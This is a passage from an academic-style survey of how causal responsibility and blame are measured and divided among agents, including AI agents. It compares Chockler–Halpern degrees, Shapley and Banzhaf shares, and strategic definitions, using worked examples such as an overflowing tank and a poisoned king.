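| AC | each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ACCS | each cause once for every alternative play that could have won | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| ACW | every pair of a cause and a witness | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| ACW-I | every pair, weighted by how much the score would have improved | 0.29 | 0.66 |

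The first agent could have won the game by changing only its opening card, and the second agent could not have. But the second agent had three alternative opening cards that could have led to a win, under eight different contingencies, while the first had only two such cards. A method that counts more of these possibilities shifts more responsibility to the second agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard the number of causes as evidence of an agent's power over the outcome. That is plausible, but the number of witnesses also depends on how many options the modeller lists. An agent whose valve has ten settings could get a higher grade than one whose valve only opens and shuts, even if both did the same thing.

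Averaging also lowers the grade of an agent that was decisive. With equal weights, the results for the tank are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Chockler–Halpern, 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Version 1, weighted average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Version 2, Chockler–Halpern, 1/(k + 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 2, Chockler–Halpern, m/n | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 2, weighted average | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

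C could have prevented the overflow on its own, but its grade falls to 1/2 because changing the valves would also have prevented it. In the elections, each majority voter gets 1/6 at 6–5 and 1/11 at 11–0. Majority voters also get a higher grade at 6–5 than at 11–0 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but the difference there is much larger. The weighted average is better suited to comparing agents' overall influence than to finding out whether one agent could have prevented the harm.

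### How people assign responsibility

Decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes, so it matters whether these grades resemble ordinary judgments. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, argue that people judge an agent's responsibility by its pivotality, which is whether it made a difference to the outcome, and its criticality, which is how important it seemed for the outcome before anyone acted. They report that a model with both explains earlier results, and that a new experiment that varied both supports the model.

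Chockler and Halpern's measure captures something like pivotality (how close a contribution came to making a difference) but leaves out criticality (how necessary it seemed beforehand). Compare a 6–5 victory under majority rule with an 11–0 vote that had to be unanimous. Every winning vote has a grade of 1 in both cases, but only under the unanimity rule did all the voters know beforehand that the result needed their support. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014), in *Attributing responsibility*, conclude that responsibility depends on both pivotality and criticality.

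Blame also depends on how an agent's contribution combines with its teammates'. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people blamed an agent more if its complement succeeded than if its substitute did. A complement is a teammate whose success the group needs in addition to the agent's own, and a substitute is one whose success can replace it. This fits the idea of counting changes, because an agent's failure is closer to being decisive if its complement has succeeded. Blame was also sensitive to the ways in which an agent could have made a difference, which gives some support to measures that consider more than the shortest route.

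The closest test for agents that act over time comes from *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg. In their simulated commute, a human and an AI share a car on an eight-by-eight grid and try to reach the human's workplace in time. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is congested, and neither knows about accidents. At one point the AI asks whether to switch drivers or, if it is already driving, whether to continue, and the human decides. Fifty participants watched 16 commutes, all of which failed, and rated each agent's responsibility from 0 to 100.

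The commutes formed eight pairs. Within a pair, the car took the same route and the human made the same decision, but because of a small difference in the grid, the opposite decision would have succeeded in only one of the two commutes. Under the but-for test, the human's decision was therefore a cause of the failure in that commute but not in the other. On average, participants rated the human 6.48 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded, which is a small difference given that the but-for verdict reverses. The 95 percent interval, −0.75 to 13.78, includes zero. However, participants had to work out the alternative route for themselves, and some may not have tried.

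They did assign more responsibility to the human when the decision was wrong given what the human knew at the time. This favors measures based on the agent's beliefs over those based only on the facts. Tsirtsis and colleagues' model predicts the human's responsibility from how expected the other decision was and how likely it was to succeed. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings for each commute, compared with 0.38 for a model that used only how long the human had driven.

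For the AI, the simpler model did better. The time the AI had spent driving correlated at 0.96 with its average ratings, compared with 0.64 for Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, although these ratings varied little between commutes. Participants also generally held the human more responsible than the AI. However, according to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, a study of drivers with AI assistants found that people assigned the assistant partial responsibility even when they considered it merely a tool.

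Participants in the commuting experiment could rate only the human and the AI, not the system's designers. The framework in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) can assign responsibility for an avoidable error to the AI, the human, or the designers of the mechanism that determines when to ask the human to intervene.

The averages in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment also hide large differences between participants. The researchers compared six models of how people judged the human, and the one based only on driving time was the best fit for 21 of the 50 participants. Next, with 11 participants, was a model based on how expected the other decision was. The full model, which gave the best predictions overall, was the best fit for only three people.

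## Dividing blame among agents with Shapley and Banzhaf values

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, so a plant cannot use them to split a repair bill. Suppose the overflow in version 1 of the tank did $60,000 of damage, and the plant wants to divide the cost among A, B and C. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of agents can achieve together, has several rules for this. They all start from a coalition value, a number v(S) for each possible group S of agents. The plant has to choose the coalition value before it chooses a rule, and the choice of coalition value can affect the split more than the choice of rule.

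For the tank, let v(S) be 1 if the overflow would not have happened had everyone in S acted safely, and 0 otherwise. In version 1, C alone could have prevented the overflow, so every group that contains C has value 1. A and B could have prevented it by both keeping their valves shut, so the group of A and B also has value 1. Neither could have prevented it alone, so each has value 0 individually.

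The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each agent the average amount by which the group's value rises when that agent joins, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. Three agents can join in six orders. A raises the value only in the order B, A, C, and B raises it only in the order A, B, C. C raises it in the other four. The shares for A, B and C are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, or $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000.

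The Banzhaf index ignores the orders and gives equal weight to every group the other agents could form. For A there are four such groups: nobody, B, C, and B with C. A raises the value of only one of them, so A's share is 1/4, and so is B's. C raises the value of every group except A with B, so C's share is 3/4. These shares add up to 1.25, so the plant would collect $75,000 for $60,000 of damage.

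With n agents, both rules have the form

share of i = Σ w_S × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum is over all groups S that do not contain i. The Shapley weight w_S is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, with |S| the number of agents in S. The Banzhaf weight is 1/2^(n−1) for every group.

In version 2, the division of blame depends on which coalition value we use. If the agents outside the group keep their policies, B opens its valve whenever A does not, so A alone could not have prevented the overflow. Every group then has the same value as in version 1, and B owes $10,000 although its valve never moved. If the agents outside the group keep their recorded actions, B's valve stays shut and A alone could have prevented the overflow. Under the Shapley value, A and C then owe $30,000 each and B owes nothing.

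### Properties that a division of blame might have

Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on blame, let the other agents keep their policies. They measure performance by J, the expected return of a joint policy. The value of a group S is its marginal inefficiency, Δ_S, which is how much higher J would have been if the group had chosen its best policies while everyone else's stayed the same. The total to divide, Δ, is the marginal inefficiency of all the agents together. They consider these properties:

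- Validity: the shares add up to no more than Δ.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly Δ.
- Rationality: the members of a group S together bear no more than Δ_S, the loss they could have avoided by themselves.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group of the others get equal shares.
- Invariance: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Contribution monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share is at least as large.
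- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher return while the others keep theirs, its share does not rise.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, and Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt this result to agents that act over time. But the Shapley value lacks rationality. In version 1, A and B each bear 1/6 of the loss, although neither could have avoided any of it alone.

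Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index with three other rules. Marginal contribution assigns each agent its own Δ_i, the loss it could have avoided alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as rationality allows. The last rule, average participation, is their own. For each of the 2^n − 1 non-empty groups S, it splits Δ_S equally among the group's pivotal members, those that add something to at least one group, and then it averages the results over all the groups.

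The table gives each rule's shares for version 1 and the properties it lacks.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | rationality, performance monotonicity |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.25 | validity, efficiency, rationality, performance monotonicity |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | validity, efficiency, rationality |
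| Max-efficient rationality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | efficiency, symmetry, both kinds of monotonicity |
| Average participation | 4/21 | 4/21 | 1/3 | 5/7 | rationality, contribution monotonicity; has weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity |

Two of the rules assign all the blame to C, because C alone could have prevented the overflow. They have the same drawback as the but-for test, under which neither valve is a cause.

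### Why an agent can be blamed more after it improves

No rule for dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with an example in which two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once. The table shows the team's reward.

| | Second agent: 0 | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
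| First agent: 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First agent: 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team earns nothing, a loss of 2, and either agent could have prevented the whole loss by choosing 2. Each agent's blame is 1, by symmetry and efficiency.

Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9, which leaves a loss of 1.1. The team now earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does, so by invariance the second agent's share is 0. By efficiency, the first agent bears the whole 1.1. The first agent has improved the result, yet its share has risen from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

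If the shares are fines, the first agent is better off doing nothing useful. One could still defend its higher share, because by choosing 1 it also took away its partner's chance to put things right, so it alone was responsible for what remained.

Average participation avoids the problem in this example, where the first agent's share falls from 1 to about 0.73, but it does not always do so. If action 1 earned 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first agent's share would rise from 1 to about 1.27. Triantafyllou and colleagues guarantee performance monotonicity for their rule only if the policy change does not affect which agents are pivotal.

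They also looked for the problem in a simulation. Two agents control a single figure on an eight-by-eight grid with a goal and some squares that carry penalties. The first agent steers, sometimes with mistaken beliefs about those penalties. The second can override it for a small penalty, in which case the figure makes the best move. The second agent plans its interventions using a model of the first, and the experimenters varied that model's accuracy.

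Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overriding agent received the least blame when its model of its partner was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, it received less blame with a wrong model than with a correct one. An agent trying to minimise its Shapley share could therefore have benefited from planning with a false belief about its partner.

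### When several agents have to change together

The rules differ most when no agent could have avoided the loss alone. Take four interchangeable agents and a total loss of 1, which they would have avoided if at least m of them had acted differently. Each rule assigns the following total blame.

| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
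| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 11/15 | 5/15 | 1/15 |

At m = 1, marginal contribution assigns each agent the entire loss. From m = 2, it assigns them nothing, because no agent could have made a difference by changing only its own policy. An agent's Banzhaf index is the fraction of the eight possible groups of the other agents that are exactly one agent short of the m needed to avoid the loss. That is one group in eight at m = 1 and three in eight at m = 2, so the four agents' shares add up to 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 times the loss at m = 1 and 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 times the loss at m = 2.

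Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but it assigns only 1/15 of the loss when all four agents have to change. This is a serious weakness, because people are especially likely to disagree about who was at fault when everyone has to change. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that their rule accounts for less of the loss in exchange for its other properties.

Their own experiment had four agents moving through a graph with an upper and a lower level. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The team earned 1 at each step if the combined weight of the agents on the lower level reached a threshold, and lost 1 otherwise. The thresholds tested were 1, 7, 9 and 10, which require at least one, two, three and four agents on the lower level, but all four agents always chose the upper level. The results show the same pattern. Marginal contribution assigned too much blame at threshold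 1 and none at threshold 7, the Banzhaf index assigned too much at threshold 7, and the Shapley total stayed constant.

When agents have unequal weights, their influence also need not be proportional to weight. With a threshold of 7, the Shapley shares are 1/12, 1/12, 1/4 and 7/12. The agent that counts for 2 has the same share as the one that counts for 1, because each matters only when both join the agent that counts for 4.

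### Shares when the policies are uncertain

An investigator who doesn't know what policies the agents were following could estimate them and compute each agent's share of the blame from the estimate. In the experiments by Triantafyllou and colleagues, this typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They also tried computing the shares from whichever plausible joint policy has the highest return. The total blame is then never too high, but a single agent's share can still be too high.

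Their third approach gives each agent the lowest share of blame it would receive under any plausible joint policy. They call the result Blackstone-consistent, after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer.

Suppose that in version 2 the log does not show whether B was ready to open its valve or switched off. If B was ready, the Shapley shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If B was switched off, A could have prevented the overflow alone, and the shares are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Each agent's Blackstone-consistent share is the lower of its two figures, which gives 1/6, 0 and 1/2. No agent pays more than its Shapley share in either case, but a third of the bill, or $20,000, remains unassigned.

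In the simulations, the Blackstone-consistent version of average participation came closest to the shares that the same rule would have assigned with full knowledge. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value was further from its own full-knowledge shares but assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small. Closeness to the full-knowledge shares is only a limited advantage because, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out, a rule that never blamed anyone would be unaffected by uncertainty.

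They also warn that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behavior. If every doubt lowers an agent's share of the blame, an operator can also lower its own share by keeping poor logs. A plant that used Blackstone-consistent shares would probably need a separate penalty for missing records.

### What the agents outside the group do

Mu and Najib determine whether an agent is responsible by what its strategy helps to guarantee, and they use the Shapley value to measure how responsible it is. Their coalition value reverses the one from 2021. A coalition's value is the lowest probability of harm that the agents outside it can achieve while its members keep their strategies.

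In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The collision happens only if neither car stops, so its probability would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That 0.12 was unavoidable, which leaves 0.88 to divide. The table gives the value of each group under both definitions.

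| Group | Harm the group could have prevented (2021) | Harm that remains if only the others act well (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.12 |
| First car | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second car | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both cars | 0.88 | 1 |

Under the 2026 definition, the first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Under the 2021 definition, it adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48 if it joins second, so its share is again 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24 under both definitions.

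The two definitions give the same Shapley values for the probability of a harm because the 2021 value of a group equals the 2026 value of all the agents minus the 2026 value of the agents outside the group. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) defines two games related in this way as duals, and *Game theoretic foundations of the Gately power measure for directed networks* (2023) notes that the Shapley value is the same for a pair of dual games that it studies. An investigator who uses the Shapley value therefore does not have to choose between the two definitions. The choice does matter for average participation, which assigns a total of 5/7 in version 1 of the tank under the 2021 definition and 3/7 under the 2026 definition.

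Mu and Najib find it intuitive that the first car bears more responsibility, because it had a better chance of stopping. But by the same reasoning, the second car's share would fall to 0 if its brakes did not work at all. The second car's owner could lower that car's share by neglecting the brakes, unless the model counts maintenance as an action.

*MACIE* (2025), a system for explaining the behavior of groups of agents, computes a coalition's value differently, with its members following the policies they learned and all other agents following a baseline policy. The choice of baseline can change the shares. If the baseline for the tank is to keep the valves shut and halt the flow, the Shapley shares in version 1 are again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If it is to keep the valves shut and leave the flow alone, C did what the baseline prescribes, so C bears nothing and A and B bear 1/2 each.

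### A broader outcome can lower an agent's share

The wording of the outcome can also change the shares. Mu and Najib state that broadening the outcome does not reduce an agent's responsibility, provided that the broader outcome is avoidable. The tank is a counterexample. In version 1, A's share for the outcome "the tank overflowed" is 1/6. Either A or C alone could have prevented the narrower outcome "the tank overflowed while A's valve was open", A by keeping its valve shut and C by halting the flow, but B could have done nothing to prevent it. A and C therefore bear 1/2 each for the narrower outcome, so broadening it reduces A's share from 1/2 to 1/6.

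The proof assumes that if every group's value is at least as high for one outcome as for another, every agent's share is too. This is wrong because the Shapley value depends on the differences between groups' values. The mistake does not affect the efficiency, symmetry and invariance of Mu and Najib's shares, which they prove separately. But it means that a party who wants A to pay more can triple A's share by describing the overflow more narrowly.

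### Blaming the group before its members

Friedenberg and Halpern define blameworthiness for groups because the individual definition leaves each of the 100 fishermen almost blameless. They keep the individual formula but compare what the group did with what it could have brought about by coordinating, taking into account how difficult it would be to coordinate. They assign a degree of blameworthiness to each subgroup, then use these degrees as coalition values to calculate each member's share with the Shapley value.

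If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating is so difficult that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, the group's blameworthiness may be close to 1. In the tank example, if A and B had no way to coordinate, the group of A and B has a value of 0. C then bears all the blame in version 1, assuming that halting the flow would have had no downside.

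The shares depend on the agents' beliefs, as an example with a committee of seven shows. A bill needed four yes votes and failed because five members voted no. One of the five had thought that each colleague had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She had also thought that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost another 2,000. The table shows how the result changes for members who differ from her in one respect.

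| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| The member described above | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Social pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Colleagues have only a 40 percent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes still bears some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. The group is less to blame in the third row than in the first, because it could have done less to change the outcome, but the member's share of the blame is larger. Friedenberg and Halpern explain that when pressure is less effective, each member's own vote can matter more.

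The total blame to divide ranges from 0.157 to 0.560, depending on whose beliefs and vote the calculation uses. If the committee had to pay for the consequences, it would first have to agree on one set of beliefs, perhaps those a reasonable member should have held.

The method only partly solves the problem of the fishermen. The group can now be fully to blame, but if the fishermen are all alike, symmetry and efficiency limit each one's share to 1/100. That is slightly less than the 1/91 that a fisherman's degree of blame can reach.

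### Whether rules for sharing costs suit blame

Shapley proposed his value as a way to distribute benefits among agents who gain by coordinating, and others later used it to share costs and for quite different purposes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, uses an approximation of the Shapley value to train teams of language-model agents. The value seems to fit damages well, where somebody has to pay a definite sum. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, argue that the axioms behind it agree with fundamental principles of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, they apply it to cases like version 1.

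Efficiency is harder to justify for blame, which has no obvious total. Suppose a third controller also opens a valve in version 1, and any one of the three valves would have flooded the tank. The Shapley value now gives each of these three controllers 1/12 and C 3/4. A's share has halved, although A did exactly what it did before, because another agent behaved badly too. Together, the three controllers who opened valves bear 1/4, less than the 1/3 that two of them bore before. With k open valves, each of these controllers has a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) and C has k/(k + 1), so C's share approaches 1 as k grows.

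Someone could defend this as a way to split a bill, because C was the only agent who could have prevented the damage without help. It is harder to accept as a judgment of blame, because it implies that A can become less blameworthy by recruiting an accomplice.

Another objection is that some collective blame may not be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who in 1968 compared group responsibility to the flavor of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a definite contribution by each. They think he would reject efficiency. The law does not always divide liability either. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think liability rules also serve purposes other than assigning blame,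 so they do not conclude that each defendant is fully to blame. They think degrees of blame matter again when the defendants divide the payment among themselves.

The rules also ignore whether an agent did anything forbidden. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the accident. The other was driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged only by consequences, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this objection and regard their approach as complementing one based on rules and duties.

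One way to account for agents' duties is to weight the agents. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to these two steps.

Another way is to limit the alternatives in the coalition value to what each agent was supposed to do. If C was a visitor with no duty to touch the switch, the plant can leave C's option to halt the flow out of the calculation. In version 1, only A and B together could then have prevented the overflow, so each owes $30,000 under the Shapley value. If C was the supervisor on duty, the original shares still apply and C owes $40,000.

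## Judging agents by what they could have prevented

C owes most of the repair bill because C could have prevented the overflow without anyone's help. Some researchers base responsibility itself on this kind of power. They ask whether an agent or group had a strategy that would have avoided the harm, instead of changing a recorded action and recomputing the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2019) give a simple definition in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, where a group is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it.

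The usual model is a concurrent game structure, which resembles a board game in which everyone moves at once. It lists the possible states, what is true in each state (such as whether the tank has overflowed), the moves each agent has there, and the state that follows from each combination of moves. In version 1 of the tank, A and B first choose whether to open their valves, and C then chooses whether to halt the flow. A strategy specifies an agent's move after every possible history.

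The structure describes what the agents can do, not what they would do, so it leaves out B's rule in version 2, which is to open only if A has not.

### Guarantees and hindsight

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use a game tree, in which agents move one at a time and chance may also move. If an agent cannot tell two points in the tree apart, they belong to the same information set, and the agent's strategy must treat them alike. Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility:

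- **Forward responsibility:** the group has a strategy that rules out the harm, whatever the other agents and chance do.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** the harm occurred, but at some point in the episode the group could still have ruled it out, given what its members knew between them.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the harm occurred, but a different strategy would have avoided it if the other agents had kept their strategies and chance had turned out the same way.

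In each case, no smaller part of the group may be enough.

Suppose that C can block only one of the two inlet pipes. Only A's valve is open, but C knows from the alarm only that the tank is filling. Blocking A's pipe would have prevented the overflow, so C is causally responsible. But C could not tell which valve was open, and blocking A's pipe would have failed if it had been B's, so C is not strategically responsible.

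Baier and colleagues divide responsibility within groups using the Shapley value. In one of their examples, a car accident leaves three victims, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can save one victim, and the harm is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders could prevent this, so each has a forward share of 1/4.

Now suppose that bystander 1 helps, bystanders 2 and 3 don't, and bystander 4 would have helped if, and only if, 3 had. If 3 had helped, everyone would have lived. Bystanders 2 and 4 could also have saved the remaining victims, but only together. The causal shares of bystanders 1 to 4 are 0, 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, respectively.

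The strategic result is less convincing for an episode in which bystanders 1 and 3 help but 2 and 4 do not. Baier and colleagues report that only bystander 4 is strategically responsible, because 4 knew that one more helper would save everyone. But when bystander 2 arrived, 2 and 3 could have guaranteed the same result together, though neither could alone. Under the definition, they seem to be a responsible group too. Bystander 4's share of responsibility would then be 2/3, and 2 and 3 would each have 1/6, even though 3 helped.

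Baier and colleagues prove that a group is forward responsible exactly when, for every way the harm can happen, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group meets this condition. This connects forward responsibility, which a designer can assess for the whole system, with strategic responsibility, which an investigator can assess for one episode. They also prove that causal backward responsibility is equivalent to the but-for test.

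For the original tank, all three definitions give the same responsible groups in both versions: C alone, and A and B together. A and B therefore have equal shares even in version 2.

Baier and colleagues accept a similar symmetry for Suzy and Billy. They object that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition distinguishes between them by holding Billy's miss fixed, although no agent decided that his rock would miss. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, and say that both would be morally and legally responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. A critic could reply that both assassins can be guilty of something without both having caused the death.

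Requiring a guarantee also makes the result sensitive to small risks. Suppose C's switch fails one time in a hundred. C can no longer guarantee that there will be no overflow, so only A and B together can. The strategic shares for A, B and C change from 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, even though C still had a 99 percent chance of preventing the overflow. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic that combines strategic power with probability, time and knowledge, which might avoid such jumps.

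### A king who died of the antidote

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues had already combined strategies with knowledge in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019). They consider only uniform strategies, in which an agent makes the same move whenever it has the same information.

In their example, four leaders visit a king. N has a pill with 1 gram of poison, and E has one with 3 grams. W and S have pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. A gram of antidote neutralizes a gram of poison, but a surplus of 4 grams of either is fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and none of them sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the king dies.

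No leader could have guaranteed the king's survival alone, but four groups could have:

| Group | Strategy that would have kept the king alive |
|---|---|
| N and S | both hold back |
| E and S | both hold back |
| W and S | W drops the pill and S holds back |
| N, E and W | E drops the pill and the other two hold back |

Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose dividing responsibility with a method based on the Shapley value. If a group's value is 1 if it could have guaranteed the king's survival and 0 otherwise, the Shapley shares are 1/2 for S and 1/6 for each of the others.

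The but-for test gives a different answer. The wine contained 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote, so the king died of the surplus antidote. He would have lived if either W or S alone had held back, so each of their actions is a cause by itself. The poison from N and E only brought him closer to surviving. They still share responsibility, because either of them could have guaranteed his survival together with S. Holding N and E responsible may suit a judgment about what the leaders risked, but it does not explain well what killed the king.

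Baier and colleagues object that Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition takes too little account of what agents know. The definition requires a uniform strategy, but the strategy only has to work from the state that actually occurred. When C can block only one pipe, "always block A's pipe" is a uniform strategy that would have worked that night. C is therefore responsible under the definition, even though C could only have guessed which pipe to block.

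*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) also shows that it is hard to state correctly the requirement that an agent know *how* to prevent the outcome. In its example, an agent knows how to reach the better outcome, but the route passes through a state in which she will be confused. Under a simple definition, she is not responsible for failing to take that route, although intuitively she should be.

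### When a cause is also a power to prevent

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two approaches by turning a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure. Each agent's variable becomes a choice, and each agent chooses after the agents whose variables affect its own. The model's equations give every agent a default strategy. In version 2, B's default is to open if A has not.

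Their main result is that, under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a group's actions are a cause with a given witness exactly when the group has a strategy for avoiding the outcome in a game where the witness is held fixed and everyone else follows the causal model. In version 2, the witness is B's shut valve, and A's strategy is to keep its own valve shut.

The result applies to one known context at a time, in deterministic models that have no loops and whose variables have finitely many values. Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that it generally cannot be used to find causes, because the investigator must already know the witness. But-for causes are the exception because they require no witness.

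The printed statement also omits a minimality condition, without which "exactly when" is not correct. In version 1, A and C together had a strategy for avoiding the overflow, but their actions are not a joint cause, because C could have prevented it alone. The investigator therefore has to check that no smaller group's actions would qualify as a cause, under this witness or any other.

Kerkhove and colleagues give another version in which the witness is not fixed and its agents join the group. If A's opening is a cause with B's shut valve as the witness, then A and B together could have avoided the overflow. The converse does not hold, because in version 1 A and B could also have avoided the overflow together, but A's opening is not a cause with B's open valve as the witness. We therefore cannot tell which members' actions were causes just from what the group could have prevented.

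The condition that everyone else follows the causal model matters too. In Kerkhove and colleagues' main example, a car approaches an obstacle while its human driver is distracted. A detector signals the obstacle, and a driving assistant brakes in time. Under the causal model, the assistant would not have braked without the signal, so the signal is a but-for cause of the car avoiding a collision. But the game also allows the assistant to brake without a signal, so the detector could not have guaranteed a collision by staying silent. The result therefore links causes to Baier and colleagues' causal responsibility, not to their stronger, strategic kind.

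### Ensuring, preventing and contributing

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, separates three claims about a group that are easy to confuse:

- **Active responsibility:** the group ensured the outcome. Its strategy forced the outcome whatever the others did, although with a different strategy the outcome was avoidable for at least some behavior by the others.
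- **Passive responsibility:** the group could have prevented the outcome by following a different strategy while the others kept theirs.
- **Causal responsibility:** every member contributed a move to the same minimal chain of moves that brought the outcome about.

In Karimian's example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. The second killer would have served the drink if the waiter had not. The outcome is the attempted murder.

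| | Could have prevented it | Contributed causally |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes |
| The waiter | no | yes |
| The guard | yes | no |

In the tank example, C is in the same position as the guard. Given what A and B did, C could have prevented the overflow, so C is passively responsible. But Karimian does not count doing nothing as an actual cause, so C is not causally responsible. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, by contrast, C's inaction is a cause.

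Whether C *ensured* the overflow depends on which moment the investigator starts from. Before anyone opened a valve, C could not ensure an overflow by doing nothing, because A and B might both have kept their valves shut. Once A's valve was open, C's inaction was enough to ensure the overflow, so C is also actively responsible when judged from that point.

In version 2, A is in the waiter's position and B is the second killer. The table gives the results for each agent alone, starting before anyone has moved.

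| | Ensured the overflow | Could have prevented it | Contributed causally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions: C | no | yes | no |
| Both versions: A | no | no | yes |
| Version 1: B | no | no | yes |
| Version 2: B | no | no | no |

Karimian also defines combined responsibility, which requires both passive and causal responsibility. The two killers meet this definition, but nobody in either version of the tank example does. C had the power to prevent the overflow but did not contribute to it, and A contributed but could not have prevented it alone. A and B could have prevented it together, but they do not qualify as a group either. In version 1, either opening was enough, so the two belong to separate minimal chains, and in version 2, B made no contribution. Requiring both kinds of responsibility can therefore leave a harm with no responsible party, even though several agents behaved badly.

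The result for C also depends on the design of the switch. Suppose the water flows only while C holds down a button. Holding it down is now a move that contributes to the overflow, so C has combined responsibility. Yet C faces the same choice as before, with the same knowledge and the same consequences. An investigator should hesitate to let C's responsibility depend on whether the machine runs or stops by default.

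Karimian leaves out the agents' knowledge, intentions and obligations, and suggests adding them in future work. Obligations would help most in judging C, because none of the three claims depends on whether stopping the flow was C's job.

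## Following an effect that passes through other agents

If A had kept its valve shut in version 2 of the tank, B would have opened its own. Water from B would have replaced the water from A and the tank would still have overflowed, so an investigator who compares only the outcomes sees no effect. Statisticians have methods for dividing an effect according to the route it takes, and researchers have adapted these methods to agents that react to one another.

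### Direct and indirect effects

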